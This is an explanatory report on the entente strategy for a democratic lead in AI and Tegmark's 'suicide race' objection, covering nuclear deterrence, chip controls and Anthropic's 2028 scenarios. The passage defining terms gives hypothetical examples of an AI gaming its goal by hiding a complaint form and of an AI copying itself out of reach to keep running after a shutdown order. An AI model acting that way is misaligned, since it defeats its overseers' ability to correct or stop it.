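# The Entente Strategy for Democratic AI Supremacy and the Suicide-Race Objection

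## What is the dispute about, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

The entente strategy is a plan for the United States and allied democracies to build the most powerful artificial intelligence before China and other autocracies do, and to use that lead to set the terms on which everyone else gets the technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the plan its public name in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took the name from the title of a paper then forthcoming at RAND, an American policy research institute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had made similar arguments that summer, Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and Altman in a newspaper article. All three fear that a dictatorship with the best AI would tighten its hold at home and threaten everybody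 else. Altman said the future of AI would be either American-led or authoritarian, and that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*).

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied the same month. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that companies are closer to building such a machine than anyone is to controlling one, so whichever side builds one first will lose along with everyone else. Tegmark wants both countries to hold back uncontrollable AI and press ahead with "tool AI", his term for controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals.

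Neither side thinks the technology is safe. Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over, and disagree with him only in predicting that their side will keep control. The dispute is therefore largely about how likely that is, and it divides people who work on AI safety. In a later post Tegmark described them as splitting into camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Amodei's position has since shifted. In September 2026 he called for slowing how fast companies improve their models, in an essay that Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes at length. He still wanted the democracies' lead over autocracies kept "as large as possible", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

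### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Tegmark, crediting the AI researcher Shane Legg, defines it as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, requires it to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A system would be AGI if it could do any desk job in a company, from bookkeeping to legal drafting, after the briefing a new employee gets, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI because it can do nothing else.

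Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and writes "powerful AI" instead, which sets a higher bar. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He and Tegmark therefore use slightly different definitions, but the difference matters little for their dispute, since a machine that met Amodei's description would come close to meeting Legg's.

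Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human one, inventing new technologies day and night. Since the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China agreed on in September, reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is therefore about AI in general. From here on, this report uses the word only in its technical sense.

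Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people intend, and keeping them matched as the system grows more capable. Suppose a firm tells a system to reduce customer complaints. An aligned system would find and fix the causes, while a misaligned one might make the complaint form harder to find. Companies also use the word more narrowly, for training chatbots not to produce offensive or dangerous text. Tegmark objects to this narrow use because a system can learn to avoid saying certain things without changing its goals.

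Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule an AI system. The complaints system above does not qualify, since its owners can switch it off. It would qualify if it copied itself to computers they could not reach and kept running after they ordered a shutdown. Misalignment alone is a nuisance or a hazard, and becomes a loss of control only when the system is capable enough to resist correction. People well outside Tegmark's circle now use the term "loss of control". President Xi Jinping of China warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, CBS News reported. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

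Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI. Aschenbrenner expects a trillion-dollar cluster of such chips that would draw 100 gigawatts of electricity. Because compute is physical, governments can hinder its sale more easily than they can hinder the spread of an idea. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to other countries. The United States restricts what China may buy, but it has let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China its H200 processor under licence, according to VOA.

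The argument depends mostly on the difference between an arms race and a suicide race. In an arms race, as Tegmark defines it, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish. Two navies building battleships against each other are in an arms race, which may ruin both treasuries but still leaves the larger fleet with an advantage. Two towns below the same dam, each drilling into the wall to be first to its water, are in a suicide race, because both towns flood whichever drill breaks through. Rivals in both kinds of race spend heavily and watch each other, and only the outcome differs, so nobody can tell which race the United States and China are in by observing how hard they are competing.

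Both labels also imply that the race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* casts doubt on this. It reports that US national security circles picture a sprint, which the first country to introduce AGI wins within a few years. The paper's author expects something closer to a marathon, in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. If that is right, the question of who reaches AGI first becomes much less important for both camps.

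### Why the United States and China

Many countries train AI models, but few companies make the most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier models. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading laboratories were in the United States and Britain and that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. By early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that startled the American industry, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies, and now one in China, could make frontier or near-frontier models. He counted none in any other country. Amodei runs one of the companies he counted and campaigns for export controls, so he has a stake in the question.

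The democracies have the advantage in chips. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that they have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. The American position depends on allies, which is a practical reason for the strategy to call for a coalition. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American firms design, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has been working around its disadvantage in chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B, a chip made in China, cost about $17,000 and performed much like Nvidia's A100, an older American design, which made it two to three times worse on performance for the money. He did not think this was a fatal handicap. He was more worried about electricity, because over the previous decade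 China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has.

He thought the West had the advantage in talent. China published more AI papers, but Western laboratories employed much of the key talent and had made all the key breakthroughs of recent years. He added that a spy could take much of that advantage, because a one-hour call would be enough to convey the central recipe for a model. These judgements, made by one advocate in mid-2024, explain why he thought the lead was real but fragile, but they don't show where it stands now.

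The US and Chinese governments also treat each other as their main rival in AI. In September 2026, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that CBS News quoted. Two months later, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a relationship in which the countries would compete over AI but also share methods for testing models and warn each other of serious incidents.

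### The Cold War precedents

The strategy's authors lean on the history of nuclear weapons, and each takes something different from it.

Amodei calls his offer to other countries "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of the atom through an international body. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for military purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under Amodei's offer, the coalition would distribute the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy.

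Aschenbrenner's model is the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Aschenbrenner stresses that American military power backed the arrangement, and he calls it the only path "that's been shown to work". Altman drew more on the institution than on the bargain. Axios (2024) reported that he suggested an IAEA for AI and, as another possible model, the body that has coordinated internet names and addresses since 1998.

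Aschenbrenner also uses nuclear arms control to argue that an AI treaty between equals would fail. He reasons that the agreements of the 1980s held because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who secretly built more would gain little. If both sides had cut to almost none, a small hidden programme could have overturned the balance. He thinks AI resembles the second case because a lead of a few months might be decisive, and he concludes that the democracies should get clearly ahead before offering terms.

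The history supports that sequence less well than he suggests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the United States was strong but no longer had a monopoly when Eisenhower made his offer. Washington and Moscow then worked out the 1968 treaty together. The two armed rivals agreed to restrain third countries, and neither had first forced the other to accept its terms. The entente strategy requires the main rival to accept a junior position. On this point the precedent is closer to the view of Tegmark, who expects the United States and China to adopt safety standards separately and then jointly press every other country to adopt them. Sharing nuclear technology also contributed to proliferation. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

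Amodei hopes that a lasting lead in AI could produce an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and the Cold War ended with the democracies on top. This outcome is associated with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had written of the "end of history" and the final triumph of liberal democracy. The word "eternal" matters because Amodei concedes that the original did not last, since the final triumph has not come and trade did not make China liberal, though American policymakers had once expected it to. Tegmark replies that the race would more probably end in an "eternal 1984", after George Orwell's novel, with a Big Brother that is not human.

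### The main texts, June 2024 to September 2026

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, a series of online essays.
- 25 July 2024: Sam Altman, "Who will control the future of AI?", an article in the *Washington Post*.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- 13 October 2024: Max Tegmark, *The Hopium Wars*, on the forum LessWrong.
- Late 2024: a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb; Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts it and Tegmark's public reply.
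- 4 December 2024: Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.
- January 2025: Dario Amodei, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls".
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*.
- 23 July 2025: the White House's AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures by the count of Common Dreams.
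- 26 January 2026: Dario Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to his 2024 essay.
- June 2026: Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

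## What did the 2024 essays propose?

The three texts overlap a good deal, but Aschenbrenner makes the longest argument for why the United States has to win, Altman offers a short list of policies, and Amodei proposes a named sequence of moves. Critics often treat the texts as a single plan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, cites both Amodei and Aschenbrenner for the view that powerful AI can give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else.

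All three men had a commercial interest in the outcome. Altman and Amodei run companies that would do much of the building, and Aschenbrenner had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark declines to say whether that interest shaped the argument, but remarks that tobacco and oil companies have also found creative reasons to avoid regulation.

### Aschenbrenner, June 2024

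In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for American victory. He thinks American leadership in ordinary military technology, such as hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft, is desirable but not essential, because a country that falls behind can make up for it with strength elsewhere. He argues that nothing would make up for a lack of superintelligence. A country that had it could set its automated scientists to work on weapons, fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and gain the kind of edge that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Once robots could do physical work as well, the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories would make more interceptors and drones than any rival could.

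He thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" would be enough for this. A few months might be enough if AI systems took over AI research and improved their successors very quickly, a process he and others call an intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner thinks China could still catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its technology. He most fears the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a training run produces and that make up the finished model. If China stole the weights of a system able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion without having to train such a system, and it might get through faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner therefore puts the security of the laboratories first, and he warns that they could leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He also wants the biggest computing clusters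 to be on American soil, not in dictatorships that offer easy money, and the laboratories to work with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

He expects less from chip controls. He calls the American ones "incredibly prescient" but doubts that expensive chips would stop China. By his estimate, making the processor accounts for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Even if Chinese factories spent three times as much to make each processor, the total cost of a data centre would rise by a much smaller proportion.

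Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting China to lose the race to superintelligence is that the technology could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or turn on them. He imagines robotic forces that obey one leader perfectly, while AI systems check each citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. Coups and popular revolts would no longer threaten the ruler, who could enforce one party's version of the truth indefinitely.

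He denies that this worry rests on the superiority of Western values. He writes that he believes in freedom because he does not know what the right values are, and he trusts societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. That argument counts against permanent rule by anyone, Americans included. He partly accepts this, since he expects whoever holds such power to find it very hard not to use it, and he places his hope in the system that the framers of the US Constitution designed. He is also less certain about the Chinese Communist Party than his tone suggests. He lists its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, but admits that he does not know its intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad. He thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

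Aschenbrenner calls the idea of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will sign a serious treaty only when they take AGI seriously, and that they will then also see that a rival a few months ahead might stay ahead for good. A treaty would therefore become possible just when cheating was most advantageous, and each side, fearing that the other had a secret programme, would start its own. He adds that climate treaties have achieved little on what he considers a far easier problem. Besides the comparison with nuclear arsenals described earlier, he cites the naval limits that the great powers agreed after the First World War, which he thinks made their rivalry less stable.

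The argument depends on the claim that a few months' lead would be decisive. If cheating on a treaty gained a country six months and only a modest advantage, the temptation to cheat would be weaker, and the other side would have time to notice and respond. The urgency of American victory rests on the same claim, so a reader who doubts it has less reason to fear a Chinese lead or to expect a treaty to collapse. Aschenbrenner also assumes that each government would mainly fear losing to the other. If both expected to lose control of the technology, neither would gain anything by breaking out first, and Tegmark's reply starts from that possibility.

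Aschenbrenner proposes a deal offered from a clear lead instead of a treaty between equals. The coalition would first build a comfortable lead, ideally of about two years, which he says would also leave time for safety work. Once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win", the coalition would offer terms to China and other adversaries. They would accept safety rules and limits on who could develop superintelligence, and in return the coalition would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. He expects them to accept because they would know they could not win. He wants Washington to make the offer at that point, before its rivals become desperate enough to try to sabotage Western projects by force.

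The promise of non-interference fits poorly with the rest of the chapter, where Aschenbrenner argues that a party like China's could use AI to make its rule permanent. The deal would leave the Communist Party in charge of China and give it access to part of the technology. It would protect other countries from conquest but do little for people in China. He may intend the safety rules to forbid the worst tools of repression, but he does not say so.

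The strategy's timing is also a problem. Aschenbrenner expects, in a footnote, that every power will have a strong incentive to disable its rivals' computing clusters before one of them gains a permanent lead. That incentive would be strongest for a rival in the months when the coalition was waiting for its victory to become obvious.

### Altman, July 2024

Altman's article in the *Washington Post* is far shorter and says much less about how AI might change the balance of power. He asks readers to choose between a world in which the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits widely, and one in which authoritarian governments use it to keep and expand their power. He cites two signs of the danger, Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world and China's stated aim of leading the field by 2030.

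His claim that there is no third option leaves out at least two possibilities. Perhaps neither bloc will dominate, just as no bloc came to own electricity or the internal combustion engine. AI might also escape the control of both. The claim persuades only readers who already believe that a government or group of governments will dominate.

Altman then asks the American government and American industry to get four things right:

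1. Companies should strengthen their cyberdefences and the security of their data centres, so that hackers cannot steal model weights and training data.
2. Government and industry should together build many more data centres and power plants, and the country should train more AI researchers and engineers.
3. Washington should adopt a clear commercial diplomacy for AI. It should explain how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code companies may keep in data centres abroad.
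4. The world should develop new ways of setting norms for AI, with attention to safety and a role for poorer countries, and the United States should keep talking to China.

Of Altman's proposals, only the call for better security closely matches Aschenbrenner's priorities. The second, building power plants and data centres, would directly help Altman's own company, which needs them. Amodei writes about blocking adversaries, while Altman asks for predictable rules, which matter at least as much to friendly countries that want to buy American technology as to adversaries. He thinks the existing American lead will draw countries into the coalition, and he wants developers in those countries to have easy access to open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

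On norms, he mentions a fund that countries committed to democratic AI rules could use to expand their computing capacity. This is the closest he comes to Amodei's carrot. He does not propose military superiority, say how long a lead the coalition needs, or say what it would offer China beyond dialogue.

### Amodei, October 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what powerful AI could do for biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace and the meaning of work. The entente strategy takes up only a small part of the section on peace and governance. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, welcomed the essay as optimism from a scientist with a reputation for gloom.

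Amodei proposes a strategy because he does not expect AI to favour democracy on its own. He thinks the technology will tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but in a conflict it can help either side, and it lends itself to propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need "the upper hand" when powerful AI arrives, so that they can keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and prevent human rights abuses inside those states (quoted in North, 2025). He presents the entente strategy as his "current guess" at how to gain it.

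The coalition first secures its supply chain. For advanced chips, that means protecting a few factories and toolmakers in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, where a blockade or policy change could cut off everyone's supply. The coalition then scales quickly, which in the industry means training larger models with ever more compute. Tegmark calls this phrase code for racing to build AGI. His reading seems fair, because Amodei writes in the same essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

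Meanwhile, the coalition blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Its lead therefore grows both because it speeds up and because its rivals slow down.

Amodei asks for less of a lead than Aschenbrenner does. Even a temporary "clear advantage" is enough for him. In the essay he says only that democracies "may be able to parlay" their superiority into something durable. Three months later, in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", he explained how this might happen. AI systems can eventually help make better AI systems, so a country with a temporary lead might use its models to keep it.

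The coalition uses its lead in two ways. It builds "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. He proposes no attack on anyone, and the superiority seems meant to deter rivals and make competing with the coalition look hopeless. The coalition also offers the benefits of powerful AI, which he calls the carrot, to a growing group of countries on condition that they support its strategy to promote democracy. Governments might want these benefits because, as Amodei predicts earlier in the essay, AI could bring as much progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years as human researchers would make in 50 to 100, and a government that refused to join could be keeping cures from its own citizens.

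As more countries accept the bargain, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Amodei hopes that these adversaries will eventually be better off accepting it too. They would "give up competing with democracies" to receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. In his optimistic scenario, this might lead to an "eternal 1991".

Amodei also wants democracies to win what he calls the information war. Their governments would use better AI to counter autocratic propaganda, and they might provide information channels and AI services that autocracies could not block or monitor. He imagines everyone carrying an AI more skilled than Srdja Popović, the Serbian activist who helped organise the movement that brought down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. He sees "a good chance" that free information undermines authoritarian rule when the rulers cannot censor it.

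The information war makes the bargain much harder for an autocrat to accept. If the Chinese leadership took it, the country would gain medicine and economic growth, but the leaders would face a technology that outsiders had designed to help their opponents. Because the leaders would decide, they might refuse a deal that would benefit their people. North Korea's rulers have kept power for decades in a poor and isolated country, though opening up would have made it richer. Isolation might therefore continue without ever producing the bargain.

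Amodei deliberately leaves loss of control out of his 2024 essay. He set out to describe a world in which "everything goes right", and he remarks at one point that an unaligned AI would bring the discussion back to risks. In January 2026 he described the essay as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". He wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, but his advice to scale quickly applies to a world in which nobody has yet addressed them. He can assume safe AI when describing a hopeful future, but to recommend a policy he needs some reason to think the AI will be safe by the time it is powerful, and he gives none in the passage on the entente strategy.

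Amodei's essay also contains an argument that counts against the strategy. He holds that extra intelligence soon runs into other limits, such as slow experiments, scarce data and laws that protect people. In a footnote he accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects these limits to make the effect smaller than people imagine. Readers on LessWrong objected that he seemed to picture systems only a little smarter than the best humans for five or ten years after powerful AI arrives. If he is right about the limits, they should slow weapons programmes as well, since engineers must still test prototypes and factories must still produce the weapons. A temporary lead in AI would then turn into military superiority slowly, giving rivals time to catch up. Aschenbrenner expects complete dominance within a few years, a view that suits the entente strategy better than Amodei's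 own.

### Where the word "entente" came from

"Entente" is French for an understanding between states. Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale of 1904 without forming a formal alliance. Russia made a similar agreement with Britain in 1907, and the three countries, by then known as the Triple Entente, fought Germany from 1914. Tsarist Russia was an autocracy, so a common rival held the group together rather than a shared form of government. The name fits the looseness of Amodei's coalition, whose members he does not list, better than its democratic purpose.

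Amodei wrote in a footnote that the RAND paper whose title he had borrowed laid out roughly the strategy he was describing. Tegmark, writing the same month, attributed the name to both Amodei and RAND and reported that others privately called the idea "hegemony" or "crush China".

As of late 2026, RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. It may have been renamed, circulated privately or abandoned.

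The closest published match to the missing paper came from the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, two months after Amodei's essay. In it, Zelikow and colleagues urged the United States to start "working very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Jason Matheny, who then ran RAND, was one of the four authors. No public evidence links the two papers, though the shared theme and RAND connection suggest they could be the same paper under different names.

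RAND researchers have since published differing views on AI strategy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, described six archetypal strategies and argued that the United States still lacked a comprehensive one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, state that theirs is not a plan for winning the race to advanced AI. They want the United States to prioritize measures against strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options open. RAND also published the argument, described earlier, for a marathon of AI diffusion. Individual researchers wrote these papers, so they do not show that RAND rejected the entente strategy, but they do make it misleading to call the strategy RAND's position.

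### How the three proposals compare

| | Aschenbrenner | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The United States, with democratic allies | A US-led coalition of like-minded countries | A coalition of democracies |
| How large a lead | About two years; two months would leave no margin for safety | Not stated | A clear advantage, even a temporary one |
| By what means | Secure the laboratories, build clusters in the United States, work with the military | Security, infrastructure, commercial diplomacy and international norms | Secure the supply chain, scale quickly, deny rivals chips, then combine military superiority with shared benefits |
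| What the rival is offered | Non-interference and peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and non-proliferation | Continued dialogue, with no specific bargain | All the benefits and no fight, in return for giving up competition |
| Loss of control | An extreme risk, which a long lead would give time to manage | No direct discussion; safety is a subject for international norms | Set aside, on the assumption that things go right |

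The differences affect what a government would do first. An official who followed Aschenbrenner would spend the first year on guards, background checks and computer security at the AI companies, because a stolen model would cancel the lead, while one who followed Amodei would concentrate on chip controls. A government could do both, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about how much chip controls can achieve, and a country that thought they were enough might leave its AI companies open to theft.

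Amodei and Aschenbrenner also differ on what third countries must do to share the benefits. Amodei asks them to support a strategy to promote democracy, which would deter many autocracies. In "The Project", the next chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner proposes an offer modeled on Atoms for Peace that is also open to non-democracies. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety commitments would share the peaceful benefits. Amodei would recruit partners during the race, so China would see the coalition growing and could respond with offers of its own. Aschenbrenner would wait to offer China itself a deal until the outcome was clear.

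Both plans depend on the rival recognising that it has lost. Neither author explains how anyone would know that it had, or how large a gap between the best American and Chinese models would be decisive. Washington and Beijing would also have to reach the same judgement at about the same time, although each would know much less about the other's secret work than about its own. Chinese leaders who underestimated the American lead would see no reason to accept terms, while leaders who overestimated it might conclude that they had only weeks left to act.

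## Could the democracies gain a lead large enough to be decisive?

The entente strategy works only if a lead in AI would make rivals give in to whoever had it, and if the coalition can win that lead and keep it until they do. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the claim that a lead would be decisive depends on historical comparisons and guesses about future weapons. But several research groups now measure the size of the current lead.

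### Would a lead in AI win a war?

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. According to *Situational Awareness*, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with about as many troops and tanks as the American-led force, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want to outnumber dug-in defenders by three to five times. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The attackers lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided munitions, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

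The Gulf War comparison shows what a wide gap in weapons can do, but Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on a gap in AI becoming a gap in weapons. The United States had spent many years building its arsenal and training crews to use it, and its aircraft bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

China has nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power can answer an attack with whatever weapons survive it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this threat of a second strike central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat this deterrent. He imagines sensors that find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage them, and robot factories that build thousands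 of interceptors for each enemy missile. Superhuman hacking might even shut down a rival's forces before anyone built the drones, which is partly why he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

The usual reply is that missile submarines are hard to find. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes them as small metal tubes scattered hundreds of feet deep across a vast ocean. It adds that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment and that missiles can run on technology familiar in the 1950s, which would leave a superhuman hacker less to attack. But the commentary is about American submarines, and the entente strategy requires the coalition to overpower China. China has far fewer missile submarines than the United States, and naval analysts generally consider them noisier. It relies more on missiles in silos and on trucks, so its deterrent is probably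 easier to find than the American one.

Finding most of a rival's nuclear weapons would still not be enough. Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence against an Iranian attack, in which Israel and its allies stopped 99% of some 300 missiles, as a sign of what better technology can do. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through. A government planning a first strike would need to be confident of near-perfect success without being able to rehearse against the real target. Its rival could also respond to the growing danger by building more missiles and decoys.

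Specialists disagree about whether AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that AI will end it. They accept that a state able to remove its rivals' arsenals could "threaten, coerce and dominate" them, a phrase quoted by their interviewer, Rodriguez. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues instead that a large AI lead could leave one side without a reliable second strike.

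A paper on OpenAI's website illustrates how this might happen at sea. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, the field would have moved forward by about a century by 2040. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service. The paper assumes the tenfold speed-up and does not show that AI could bring it about. If anything like it happened, though, today's confidence in submarines would have little basis.

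Limited industrial capacity is another obstacle to quick dominance. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* grants that an AGI might find the most efficient route through prepared defences, but says this would "still be far from free". Aschenbrenner's answer is mass production by robots, which would need power plants, materials and machinery that are already scarce. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that North American buyers wait more than two years on average for a large electrical transformer and that GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. These shortages now delay data centres, and they would delay robot factories too. AI could design better equipment and speed up its manufacture, but the first new factories would still have to wait for equipment from existing ones.

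Armed forces also take time to change. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, warns that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks and upend the procedures for getting new equipment to soldiers. It recommends clearing bottlenecks in those procedures as well as pursuing better AI, since the United States may not always have the best models. Paul Scharre, who studies military uses of AI, describes a competition between organisational cultures to adopt the technology. AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, according to a summary of his interview by Rodriguez. He expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, where nobody has to manufacture or ship anything.

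A lead of a year or two would therefore probably bring gains in hacking, intelligence and the control of existing drones long before it produced new fleets of weapons. These gains could be large, but a rival with a surviving nuclear force could still refuse the coalition's terms. A Chinese lead is also less frightening for this reason, because American submarines would protect the United States at least as well as Chinese missiles protect China.

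### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest recent argument that the democracies can win a long lead. The company says the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier models if they act now. The upper end of that range is the margin Aschenbrenner asked for in 2024.

In the first scenario, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028, American models are one to two years ahead, and the lead is growing. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts partners, who enlarge the market and help set the rules, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

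In the second scenario, Washington leaves the controls as they are or loosens them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get further into critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres, especially in poorer countries. China can spare older chips for these data centres because it meets its own needs with American chips it has bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

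Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and resilience, meaning each country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. It calls intelligence the most important, but concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI more quickly and selling it more cheaply. The company expects a continuing contest for advantage, with no finish line. Its promise of leverage and "breathing room" is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's promise of victory, though it gives China less reason to stop competing.

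Anthropic says a regime could deploy a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". Its examples are autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating swarms, all of which could run on equipment an army already owns. The claim therefore fits cyberwarfare and existing drones much better than the new weapons Aschenbrenner has in mind.

The argument that the lead would last depends on compute. Companies with more of it can run more experiments and find better training methods, and their models can then help to build the next ones. Anthropic reports a projection, based on the two companies' product plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

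Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reach a similar estimate by a different comparison. They put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4% of the American level in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. They also estimate that about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, and 14% in China. Aschenbrenner thought there was a reasonable chance that China would make advanced chips on a large scale within a few years. Two years later it had not, which supports Amodei's confidence in chip controls. Aschenbrenner's worry about electricity has proved better founded. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, so it has more than enough power for every chip it can make.

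Anthropic has a stake in the policies it recommends. It competes with the Chinese companies it wants Washington to restrict, some of which give their models away, and it would profit from two of its other recommendations, a law against copying models through their answers and government help for American AI exports. It also chose the two scenarios, one in which Washington follows its advice and the democracies win, and one in which Washington ignores it and they lose their lead. The company does not include a scenario in which Washington tightens controls and China stays close anyway, or one in which the controls push China to build a chip industry that eventually catches up. It mentions the second possibility but says little evidence supports it so far.

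### How large is the lead now?

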